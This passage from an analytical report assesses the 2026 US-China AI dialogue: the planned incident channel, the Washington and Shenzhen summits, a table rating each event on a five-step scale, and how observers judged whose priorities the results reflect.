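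It is also unclear whether the AI session planned for November took place, since neither government appears to have announced one. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as the "next exchange", and Bessent's speech beforehand suggests that the Americans saw it that way. Officials may instead have met without publicity. If they held no separate session, they missed the only date set for the dialogue.

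The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit near Miami. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be among the unresolved issues there. In Shenzhen the two sides had also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The plan could give the AI dialogue a fuller schedule, though Xinhua's description of it did not mention AI.

The table places each event on the five steps.

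| Date in 2026 | Event | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| July | Both governments plan a dialogue | None yet |
| 20 September | Bessent and He meet in New York | A meeting |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel | A standing channel, on paper |
| 10 November | Bessent expects the two sides to compare testing methods | None, because it is one side's expectation |
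| 19 November | Reported "minimum guardrails" | None, for lack of an official text |
| 19–20 November | Bessent's account of a rule on military AI | A shared statement, if Beijing confirms it |

Nothing so far reaches the fourth step. The incident channel could reach it if either government used the channel to reveal a failure it would otherwise have kept secret. The channel might also reach the fifth step in a limited way, because a country that discovered an intrusion on its own networks would know whether the other had warned it. Failures that caused no damage abroad would be much harder to check.

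### How observers judged the results

One of the most dismissive American comments came from US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who said that the Washington summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). His remark need not contradict the White House's list of results. Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the summit and officials had announced the plan in advance, so the presidents may have added little. Still, Greer's wording suggests that the administration did not consider the results a breakthrough.

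On regulating advanced AI, Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is," and he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after it breaks the law, but they do not test a model before its release. His answer concerned American rules more than the dialogue, but it affects what the dialogue can achieve, because a president who will not change the rules for American developers can exchange warnings with Beijing but has little to offer at the fourth step.

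Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the talks but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. His statement publicly rules out the leading role China wants for the United Nations.

Others saw more progress in the talks. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) reported analysts' view that the AI channel might prove the most consequential result of Xi's visit and matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. That extension is a low bar, since it was for only two months. Speaking about the whole US-China relationship, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested "an effort to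 make that stability more durable and institutionalized".

That description of the second step is fair and takes account of where the two governments started. Shortly before the New York meeting, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable for the two leading AI powers to have gone more than two years without an official dialogue. She thought practical cooperation could exist alongside competition. An agreed text and a planned incident line are a clear improvement on having no official dialogue.

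Wang's argument depends on what happens between summits. Kelly and colleagues called for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, but so far nearly all the known progress on AI has come within days of a meeting between the presidents. If the dialogue advances only when Trump and Xi are about to meet, any quarrel that keeps them apart could stall it. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries faced a shared risk from AI, but saw competition as a threat to their cooperation.

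### Whose priorities the results reflect

Bessent's main request in May was a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but none had appeared by December. Neither government's AI passage in September mentions those actors. The Americans did get the incident channel they proposed in New York. Either government could use it to warn the other that criminals had stolen a model, but it would not stop criminals from getting one. Beijing published no statement accepting American best practices or values as the starting point.

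Beijing got less of what the sceptics thought it wanted. The AI texts do not provide for joint development, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Only the word "benefits", in the phrase "risks and benefits", reflects China's wish to discuss development as well as danger. Beijing did better at securing equal standing. Both countries take part on the same terms, and neither text ranks them or makes one responsible for setting the standards.

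The incident channel can't be clearly credited to either side, because Bessent proposed it in September but Xiao had recommended one in May. Both governments could want such a channel for their own protection, and neither had to make a concession on chips or models to get it.

By autumn the two presidents had also partly swapped the roles that the sceptics gave their governments. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. Xi spoke about safety risks again in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump wanted more cooperation in "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy. The English version omits this.

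Each side chose what suited it for its readout, and Trump's list suggests that he was thinking more of sales than of joint research. Xi called for human control but proposed no limit on Chinese developers to go with it. Still, the two countries were not simply divided between American support for control and Chinese support for development. In September, Trump opposed new limits on American companies while his own Treasury Secretary was asking Beijing to help manage the risks.
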